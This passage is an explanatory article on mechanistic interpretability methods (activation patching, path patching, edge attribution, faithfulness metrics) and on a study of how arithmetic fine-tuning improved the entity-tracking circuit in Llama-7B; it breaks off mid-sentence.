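# How fine-tuning changes attention heads, and why training on one task can affect another

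## Attention heads, circuits and how their causal role is tested

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific set of data. It can change how well the model does on tasks that have little to do with that data. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) report in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* that two versions of Meta's Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic got better at saying what is in a box, with 82% of answers correct, compared with 66% for the original model.

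Transfer occurs when training on one task improves or worsens performance on another. To explain a case of transfer, researchers have to find what changed inside the model and then show that this change caused the difference in performance. The tools for both steps come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a network together compute its answers.

### The parts of a transformer

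A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Llama-7B, like most language models, is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block.

Each block computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, without overwriting them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and through which all the layers communicate. A component in layer 20 can use whatever a component in layer 3 added, unless something in between cancels it.

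An MLP block works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and several run in parallel in each attention block. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last token into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes it as one term per head, one per MLP block and one for the original token vector, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed to an answer.

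Here is what a head computes. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ when it enters the layer. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head computes an attention weight

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

and then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query and $x_j W_K$ is the key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The vector $x_j W_V$ is the value, which carries information from position $j$, and $W_O$ maps it back into the residual stream. The query, key and value vectors each have length $d_h$, often 64 or 128.

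A head's query and key determine where it reads, and its value and output determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations, called the QK and OV circuits, are separable. On a question about boxes, a head can fail by attending to the wrong object, or by attending to the right object but transmitting nothing useful about it. Fine-tuning could fix either fault without affecting the other.

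Heads in different layers also combine, because $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain what earlier heads have added. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) lists three ways this can happen. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's query and affects where the later head attends. In K-composition, the output enters the key and affects how a position matches queries. In V-composition, it enters the value and changes the information the later head carries, but not where it reads from. Suppose an early head has added a signal for "second object in the list" to the last token. A later head whose query picks up that signal will read from the second object. If training sharpens the signal, the later head will read more accurately with no change to its own matrices.

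### Ways of fine-tuning

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, and training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA might add the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, so that training sets only 65,536 new numbers. This restricts the form of the change, but the change can still have a large effect on behaviour.

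LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in which weights they update, and either can be used with different training objectives. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data contain example answers, and training raises the probability of reproducing them token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward can depend only on whether the final answer is right. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average.

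Developers often run several such stages in sequence. The open Tulu-3 models went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer), then RL. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines these models stage by stage. Because a model can go through several stages, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, which for the RL stage of Tulu-3 is the DPO model.

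### Nodes, edges and circuits

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines this precisely by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one node to a later one if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Because all outputs go through the residual stream, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits.

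An edge's effect depends on what the earlier node writes and how the later node's matrices read it, not on a separate strength stored in the model. Fine-tuning can therefore make an idle edge important by changing the weights at either end, and two circuits can have the same nodes but quite different edges.

Researchers no longer accept a plot of attention weights showing that a head attends to sensible words as sufficient evidence that the head matters. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the reasons in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In some experiments, very different attention patterns led to identical predictions, and in others, removing heads with high average attention weights barely reduced performance. A plot can suggest a hypothesis about a head, but testing it requires an intervention.

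Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a head's contribution to test what the model loses without it. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Researchers often prefer mean ablation because later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation, so zero ablation can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

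### Activation patching, with an example

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output in one run with the same component's output from another run, usually on a slightly different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The following example applies it to a two-box version of the box task, using invented numbers.

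The clean prompt is "The apple is in box F, the book is in box Q. Box F contains the", and the correct next word is "apple". The corrupted prompt is the same except that it ends "Box Q contains the", so the correct next word is "book". The measure is the logit of "apple" minus the logit of "book". Researchers run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head. They then run it again on one prompt, replacing a single head's output at the last token with that head's saved output from the other prompt.

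| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of "apple" | Logit of "book" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11.0 | 14.0 | −3.0 |
| Clean prompt, head A from the corrupted run | 11.9 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Clean prompt, head B from the corrupted run | 13.8 | 11.1 | +2.7 |
| Corrupted prompt, head A from the clean run | 12.8 | 12.2 | +0.6 |

The difference changes by 6.0 between the clean and corrupted runs. Patching head A's corrupted output into the clean run changes it by 4.2, or 70% of that amount, and the model now outputs "book". Patching head B's corrupted output changes it by 0.3, or 5%. In the last row, patching only head A's clean output into the corrupted run reverses 60% of the change.

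Heimersheim and Nanda call patching corrupted activations into a clean run noising, and patching clean activations into a corrupted run denoising. Noising tests whether a component's output is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, noising either one disrupts the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

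That second arrangement occurs in real models, where some heads do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup restored about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so removing the main head would have shown only about 0.3 of its normal contribution. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head contributes little.

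The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. In the example, the two prompts differ only in the letter of the requested box, so patching identifies the components that depend on that letter. A head that helps the model predict a noun rather than a verb behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even though the correct prediction depends on it.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the effect of patching with the logit difference rather than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change the conclusions drawn about a model.

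Two extensions of the technique are useful for studying fine-tuning. Path patching lets the replaced output reach only one chosen later component, so it tests an edge instead of a whole node. Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, keeps the prompt the same and takes the replacement output from a different model, such as the fine-tuned version.

### Faithfulness

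The standard test of a candidate circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's task performance remains. This share is called the circuit's faithfulness. Prakash and colleagues define it as $F(C)/F(M)$, where $F(M)$ is the full model's accuracy and $F(C)$ is the circuit's accuracy with all other heads mean-ablated.

Hanna and colleagues instead feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit and compute faithfulness as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. With the invented numbers above, a circuit with a logit difference of +2.4 would have a faithfulness of $(2.4+3.0)/6.0$, or 90%.

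*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses another formula, $1-|F(M)-F(C)|/F(M)$. The three formulas can give different results. If a full model scores 0.60 and its circuit scores 0.66, Prakash and colleagues' ratio is 1.10, while Wang and colleagues' formula gives 0.90 because it penalises a circuit for scoring either above or below the full model.

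A circuit can also be highly faithful to a model that gets most questions wrong, so high faithfulness does not imply high accuracy. This matters when comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning, because the original model may have barely been able to do the task.

### Estimating thousands of edges at once

Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small by patching takes a separate run for each edge, and larger models have far more. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate from gradients. The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

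$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $L$ is the loss (the task measure with its sign reversed), and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the slope of that loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. The reasoning is simple. Corrupting the edge changes the input of $v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$, and for a small change the effect on the loss is roughly the slope times the change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges together.

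However, the change is often not small. Suppose an edge carries a single number $z$, and the loss is $1-z$ when $z$ is below 1 and zero when $z$ is above 1. On the clean prompt $z$ is 2, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0, so corrupting the edge raises the loss by 1. But the slope of the loss at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and discards it.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It measures the slope at several points on the straight line between the two prompts and averages:

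$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\right),$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$. If $z$ in the example moves in step with the blend, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at two of them and zero at the other three, so the average is −0.4. Multiplied by the change of −2, that gives a score of 0.8. The true effect is 1.0. EAP-IG now keeps the edge, with a score somewhat too low.

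More steps would close the gap in this toy case but not in general, because EAP-IG blends the token vectors at the model's input, and activations in later layers do not change linearly with the blend. Both methods also score each edge separately, as does exact patching of one edge at a time, so all three can underrate edges that can compensate for each other. In Hanna and colleagues' tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP, and circuits from actual patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

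The experimenter still has to decide how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues aimed to keep 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues, who used larger models and harder tasks, kept 5% of the edges and aimed for more than 70% of the performance.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives reason to be cautious about treating such a circuit as a description of a particular task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models and compared them with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, EAP-IG and a rival attribution method produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced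 accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other tasks.

Circuits for unrelated tasks overlap a good deal, which makes it harder to explain transfer by shared circuitry. Much of that overlap consists of MLP blocks, so the problem may be milder for circuits that contain only attention heads, but a claim about sharing still needs a comparison with unrelated tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, also warn that different designs of corrupted prompt for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. They propose a method that finds circuits without corrupted prompts, by comparing gradients across paraphrases.

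### Changed weights, changed outputs and changed answers

With these tools one can ask whether fine-tuning changed a head, but the question is ambiguous. It may mean that the head's weights are different. It may mean that its output is different, which can happen with the same weights if the input has changed. Or it may mean that the difference affects the model's answers on the task. Write $h(x,W)$ for the output of a head with input $x$ and weights $W$, and mark the base model with 0 and the fine-tuned model with 1. Then

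$$h(x_1,W_1)-h(x_0,W_0)=\big[h(x_1,W_1)-h(x_1,W_0)\big]+\big[h(x_1,W_0)-h(x_0,W_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the head's new weights, and the second is the effect of its new input. Either can be zero while the other is large. The two together can also be large without changing the model's answers, if nothing downstream uses the difference.

Weight changes are the easiest to measure, by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in OLMo2-13B, an open model, the change was minimal in the early layers and climbed steadily after the midpoint. This measurement shows where training changed the weights, but not which changes improved anything. The study tested that separately by swapping blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models and evaluating the hybrids.

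A change in inputs alone can change where a head attends. *When Context Changes* (2026) studies cases in which the small model Pythia-160M fails to use the current value of something that the text has updated. The model's weights stay fixed, yet when it makes these errors, the most important heads' attention scores disfavor the current value, while what the heads transmit changes little. For one head in layer 8, replacing what twelve earlier components fed into its key recovered 86% of the gap in attention scores and 75% of the gap in the final answer scores. A difference in that head's behavior before and after fine-tuning would therefore not be enough to show that training had altered the head itself. Similarly, cross-model patching can show that a head's new output improves the answer, but not whether the head's own weights or its inputs made the output new.

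Gupta and colleagues run both kinds of test on the same behaviour, the tendency of a model to drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the hint reversed most of these switches in three of the five models they tested, so the heads do contribute to the behaviour. But when they copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the assistant-trained model, its behaviour barely changed. They note that a transplanted head still reads inputs from the other layers of the model that receives it, so the result rules out only the copied weights as the source of the difference between the two models. A control run suggests that the transplant method can detect an effect, because copying the early layers of the SFT model into its base model made the base model follow hints more often.

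## The circuit Llama-7B uses to find what is in a box

In a 2024 paper, Prakash and colleagues examined whether arithmetic training had given Meta's 2023 model Llama-7B a new way to find what is in a box or had improved one it already had. They first had to work out how the original model did this task.

### The task and the four models

Each prompt describes seven boxes and then asks about one of them. Here is a prompt of the kind they used:

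> The hat is in Box R, the book is in Box C, the apple is in Box W, the cup is in Box B, the train is in Box N, the map is in Box T, the bill is in Box H. Box W contains the

The correct next token is "apple". The letters are random and every object is a single token, so one prediction is enough to check whether the model is right. Guessing among the seven objects at random would give an accuracy of 0.14.

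Prakash and colleagues adapted this task from a test by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster in which objects also enter, leave and move between boxes. In the 2024 version, the boxes' contents never change, which makes the task much easier because a model can copy the answer from the opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that copying works for boxes that no operation affects. A later section covers the harder test.

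They also reversed the word order of the description, from "Box F contains the apple" to "the apple is in Box F". With the original order, a model could search the text for an earlier "Box F contains the" and copy whatever came next. The new order removes this match, so the model has to connect the letter to the object in some other way.

The study compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations that chatbot users had shared on the site ShareGPT. In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) trained Goat-7B on about a million synthetic problems in adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing whole numbers. A typical problem is 593295 times 7, and the target answer restates the calculation before giving the result. For long multiplication and division, the answer also includes the working. Prakash and colleagues made FLoat-7B themselves, using the same training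 data as Goat-7B but full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

Liu and Low applied LoRA only to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. They used rank 64, which gave about 67 million trained parameters, compared with nearly 7 billion in the full model. The MLP blocks of Goat-7B therefore have the same weights as those of Llama-7B.

On 500 box prompts, Llama-7B scored 0.66 and Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations, scored 0.67. A one-point difference on 500 prompts could easily be chance, so conversation training had no detectable effect. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic, both scored 0.82, and a 16-point gain is far too large to be chance. The gain was the same whether training used LoRA to change only the attention matrices or changed every weight.

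The two arithmetic models share one dataset, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence that arithmetic helps. Vicuna-7B's training also differed from theirs in more than subject matter. Arithmetic answers involve a lot of exact copying from the question, which might explain the benefit. Prakash and colleagues did not test this, but looked for the difference inside the models.

### Path patching, step by step

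The researchers found the circuit mainly by using path patching, a variant of activation patching that tests one connection at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method and used it to trace how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name.

For each of 300 box prompts, Prakash and colleagues made a noised prompt with different objects, different letters and a different question. To test whether a head directly affects the output, the method runs the model three times:

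1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the noised prompt and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original prompt again with the tested head's output taken from the noised run. Hold every other head at its saved output from the original run, and let the MLP blocks recompute.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the change from spreading through them. If the prediction gets worse, the information must have gone from the tested head to the output without passing through another head.

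To test a connection between two heads, the third run stops at the receiving head and records the resulting query or value vector. A fourth run inserts that vector into the receiving head on the original prompt, and the rest of the model computes normally.

The score for a path is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the correct object in the original run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is its probability after patching. If patching lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. Prakash and colleagues kept the paths with the most negative scores. A head that works against the correct answer gets a positive score, because disrupting it helps, and so it never enters the circuit. This becomes important when the circuit does better than the full model.

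The noised prompts keep the sentence pattern but change the object, the letter and the object's place in the list all at once, so the search cannot show which of the three a head carries.

Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the logits (Group A), which attend mostly to the correct object. They then looked for the heads that most affect Group A's queries (Group B), then those that most affect Group B's values (Group C), and finally those that most affect Group C's values (Group D). The table uses the prompt about Box W and numbers the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31.

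| Group | Where it acts | Where it mainly attends | What it feeds | Layers | Heads found | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Last token, "the" | "apple" | The logits | 14–29 | 50 | 40 |
| B | Last token, "the" | "W" in the question | Queries of Group A | 11–19 | 10 | 7 |
| C | "W" in the question | "W" in the description | Values of Group B | 1–13 | 25 | 20 |
| D | "W" in the description | Its own segment, "the apple is in Box W" | Values of Group C | 8–12 | 5 | 5 |

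### One prompt through the four groups

The model processes the prompt in the opposite order to the search. Group D heads at the "W" in the description attend to the tokens of that segment and add the information to the residual stream. They can attend to "apple" from that position because the object comes before the letter, and attention only reaches backwards.

Group C heads attend from the "W" in the question to the earlier "W" and copy information from it. Group B heads then move that information from the question's "W" to the last token. The information enters the Group A heads' queries there, and those queries then match the key at "apple". Group A heads attend to "apple", copy from it and raise its logit.

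Group A reads the answer directly from the word "apple" in the last step, so Groups D, C and B only need to carry enough information to direct Group A's attention to that token. The experiments in the next section show that this information is the object's position in the list.

Prakash and colleagues checked this route with a cruder method that doesn't require choosing heads. They blocked all attention from the last token to one earlier token, in every layer, and then unblocked the layers one at a time to see when accuracy recovered. They found that the last token needs information from the letter in the question, which it reads in earlier layers, and from the correct object, which it reads in later ones. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen token did not reduce accuracy. The same test at the question's letter showed that it needs information from the earlier mention of that letter.

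The published lists of heads are messier than the diagram. Eight of the 20 heads in Group C are in layer 8 or below, and Group D begins at layer 8, so those eight cannot receive anything from Group D and must use something else already present at the earlier "W". Head 23 in layer 11 belongs to Groups B, C and D because it acts at three different tokens. The circuit's "72 heads" are 72 pairs of a head and a token position, and they involve 67 of the model's 1,024 heads. Prakash and colleagues said in a talk on the study that the whole model has 55,296 such pairs, so the circuit contains about 0.13% of them.

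Four of the five original authors later returned to these groups in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which used two automated systems based on Claude Opus 4.1 to describe what each head in the circuit does. Both systems found several Group A heads whose behaviour did not consistently fit the original description.

Haklay and colleagues also tested the grouping by swapping weights between heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They summarised the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The published groups scored 0.17 and random groupings scored −0.24. The four groups are therefore better than arbitrary, but a head's group is only an approximate guide to what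 that head does.

### From 90 heads to 72

Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cutoff, so Prakash and colleagues chose to keep 90 in the first round, then removed those that added little.

Since heads can cover for each other, removing them one at a time would not have been a fair test. So for each head $v$ they first removed a set $K$ of other heads from its group, chosen as the ones most likely to hide its contribution, and then asked how much difference $v$ made:

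$$\frac{F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))}{F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))}.$$

Here $F$ is accuracy and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$. The threshold for keeping a head $v$ was a contribution of 1%, and applying it removed 18 heads. For example, suppose the circuit scores 0.500 without $K$. If removing $v$ as well lowers the score to 0.490, $v$ contributes about 2% and is kept. If the score falls only to 0.498, $v$ contributes 0.4% and is removed.

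Llama-7B still had an accuracy of 0.66, the same as the full model, when every head outside the remaining 72 was mean-ablated and all MLP blocks were left running. The choice of heads matters, since ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position had an average accuracy of 0.00. This is below the 0.14 expected from random guessing among the objects, because a model with a random circuit usually doesn't even name the right kind of thing.

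The circuit's 72 heads are enough for the base model's accuracy, but they are not everything in Llama-7B that can do this task. Prakash and colleagues removed each group of heads in turn, once from the isolated circuit and once from the full model. Without Group A, the isolated circuit scored 0.00 but the full model still scored 0.19. Without Group B, the scores were 0.02 and 0.23. Other heads in the full model must be able to do part of the same work, either all the time or only when the usual heads are missing.

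### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so every head in Llama-7B has a counterpart at the same position in the three fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues kept the same 72 heads in each of those models and mean-ablated the rest.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Random circuits | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
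| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

For Goat-7B, faithfulness is $0.73/0.82 = 0.89$, so heads that the researchers selected entirely by their effects in Llama-7B account for 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy.

Subtracting a baseline from both scores would barely change the result here. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the fully ablated model's score as the baseline. With the random circuits' score of 0.01 instead, Goat-7B's figure is $0.72/0.81$, which is still 0.89.

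The base model's circuit is a list of places in the network. When it is tested in Goat-7B, the heads at those places have Goat-7B's weights, which arithmetic training has changed. Those heads do the task better after training, which is why the circuit scores 0.73 in Goat-7B while the whole base model scores only 0.66.

Goat-7B's MLP blocks are identical to Llama-7B's, and in this test every head outside the list contributes only a fixed average. Goat-7B's seven-point gain must therefore come from new weights in the listed heads, unless the averages themselves caused it. Seven points is not a large margin on 500 prompts, but FLoat-7B shows nearly the same gain. The other nine points of Goat-7B's improvement depend on heads outside the list.

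### Searching again after training

Next, Prakash and colleagues ran the search from the beginning in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. They found the same four groups at the same token positions and in similar layers, with the same kinds of connection between them. But each circuit had 175 heads.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
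| A | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

The researchers describe the new circuits as approximate supersets of the original one and conclude that fine-tuning added components to it. The supersets are only approximate because 18 of the original 72 heads do not reappear in the same group. Five of those 18 appear in Goat-7B's list at the same token, but in Group B instead of Group A. The heads with the largest effects in Llama-7B mostly kept large effects after training.

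The growth from 72 to 175 heads is hard to interpret because the searches did not start with the same number of heads. Prakash and colleagues took 90 heads into the pruning stage for Llama-7B and 200 for each of the two arithmetic models, so the Llama-7B search could not have found a circuit of 175 heads even if the model used one.

Group D shows the problem most clearly. Pruning kept all five heads initially selected for this group in Llama-7B and 39 of the 40 selected in Goat-7B. Since pruning removed almost none, the group's size mostly reflects how many heads the researchers started with, and a longer starting list for Llama-7B might have left many more in the group. A fair comparison of sizes would start with 200 heads in all three models.

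### The new circuits in the old model

Many of the "added" heads seem to have been useful already, before any arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues ran the two new circuits inside the original Llama-7B. The circuit from Goat-7B scored 0.77 and the one from FLoat-7B scored 0.69, both above the full model's 0.66. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so size alone doesn't explain these scores.

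With the heads on the Goat-7B list, Llama-7B's original weights can therefore reach an accuracy of 0.77 when most of its other heads are mean-ablated. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of those other heads make the correct answer less likely. That fits how they built the circuits, because the search selects only heads that help, and mean ablation then neutralises any that hurt. If so, arithmetic training could have helped at least partly by reducing interference with heads that already worked.

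However, a score above the full model's can be a side effect of the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reexamines the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and finds that its faithfulness score depends on whether one ablates nodes or edges, the type of ablation, and the number of prompts used to compute the averages. In one version the median score was well over 100%. The gap between 0.77 and 0.69 also suggests that these scores are sensitive to small differences, since they come from two lists of equal size, taken from two models with the same training data and run in the same base model. I would not rely much on the exact value of 0.77, though it is evidence against the idea that the extra heads became useful only through training.

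### What "the same circuit" can mean

The evidence that fine-tuning left the circuit in place is stronger for Vicuna-7B than for the arithmetic models. In Vicuna-7B, the original 72 heads give almost all of the model's accuracy, and fine-tuning did not improve that accuracy. In the arithmetic models, the original heads still give most of the accuracy, but full accuracy requires other heads, and these searches don't show how many of those were already contributing in Llama-7B.

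Even the 175-head circuits leave out some of the relevant heads. Goat-7B's circuit scores 0.81 on its own and the full model scores 0.82, so the circuit is nearly perfect by the usual measure, faithfulness. Yet when Prakash and colleagues removed all 68 Group A heads, which supposedly fetch the answer, from the full Goat-7B, it still answered 41% of the prompts correctly. FLoat-7B answered 51% correctly without its own Group A heads. Llama-7B answered 19% correctly, even though only 40 heads were removed. The arithmetic models evidently have other heads that can fetch the answer, and a circuit can pass the faithfulness test without including them.

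The comparison also tests the heads more than the connections between them. Mean-ablating everything outside the list leaves open all the routes between the listed heads, including those that path patching did not identify, so the test would not detect a change in which routes the model uses. In the repeated searches, the groups again feed each other's queries and values in the same order, which is some evidence against a large rearrangement, but Prakash and colleagues did not compare the individual connections.

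A shared list of heads also does not show that those heads do the same job. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used a similar backward search in CodeLlama-13B, a larger Meta model with extra training on code. They compared the heads that retrieve an object from the opening description with those that retrieve one from a later sentence putting it into the box. Both searches found the four groups A to D, so the arrangement is not unique to Llama-7B.

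The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in Groups A and B and very few in Groups C and D. Tang and colleagues then patched one group at a time between the circuits to test which groups were interchangeable. Group D was the most interchangeable, even though the circuits shared almost none of its heads, so different heads were performing much the same function. They conclude that similar function neither follows from shared components nor requires them.

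The same caution applies to the 54 heads that Llama-7B shares with each arithmetic model. This overlap makes it unlikely that training built a separate mechanism, but it does not show whether each group of heads still passes on the same kind of information. Testing this requires prompts that change the object, the letter and the position separately.

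## What arithmetic training improved in that circuit

Prakash and colleagues next tested whether the heads pass on the object, the letter or the position, first in Llama-7B and then in the fine-tuned models. Finally, they copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B to find which step the arithmetic models do better.

### Separating object, letter and position

For these tests they used desiderata-based component masking, a method that *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced to find the parts of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value in short arithmetic problems. A desideratum states how the model's answer should change when researchers patch the components they are looking for. It consists of many triples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. Researchers run the model on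 the original prompt, replace the components' activations with those from the alternate prompt, and check whether the model gives the target answer.

Prakash and colleagues illustrate their three tests with three-box prompts, although the experiments used seven boxes:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | document in Box X | pot in Box Y | cross in Box Z |
| Alternate | book in Box A | cup in Box B | computer in Box C |

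The question in the original prompt is always about Box X, so the correct answer is "document". The tests differ only in the question at the end of the alternate prompt.

| Test | Alternate prompt asks about | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup |
| Label | Box Y | pot |
| Position | Box C | cross |

In the object test, the original prompt doesn't mention a cup, so the model can answer "cup" only if the patched heads carry that object. In the label test, the question in the alternate prompt is about Box Y, which that prompt doesn't describe. Box Y in the original prompt contains the pot, so if the patched heads carry the letter, the model should answer "pot".

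The position test relies on Box C being third in the alternate prompt. If the patched heads carry "third", the model should name the third object in the original prompt, the cross. If they carry the object, it would name "computer" instead, and if they carry the letter C, no box in the original prompt would match.

Group A alone has 40 heads and therefore about a trillion possible subsets, too many to test one by one. The method instead gives each head $i$ an adjustable number $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the head's output with the blend

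$$w_i\, v_i + (1-w_i)\, v_i^{\text{alt}},$$

where $v_i$ is its output on the original prompt and $v_i^{\text{alt}}$ its output on the alternate prompt. At $w_i=1$ the head is untouched, and at $w_i=0$ it is fully patched. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to lower

$$-\,\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1-w_i).$$

The first term rewards a higher logit for the target answer, and the second adds a small penalty for each patched head, which keeps the set small. After training, Davies and colleagues round each number to 0 or 1 to get a mask, which lists the heads to patch. Because this method patches all the heads in the mask together, it can find heads that have little effect individually.

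Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each test in each group, using 1,000 examples and a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ per patched head. With this penalty, patching one more head improves the objective if it raises the target's logit by more than 0.01. This threshold is low, so a head on the list may not matter much.

The choice of desiderata matters too, as Davies and colleagues found in LLaMA-13B. They first required only that patching from a prompt with a different value of the variable change the answer to match. Training selected ten MLP blocks, mostly late ones, which met this requirement on 93% of held-out problems. If these blocks carried only the variable's value, patching them from a prompt with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, should have left the answer unchanged. But the model kept its original answer only 11% of the time, so the blocks were probably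 writing the final result.

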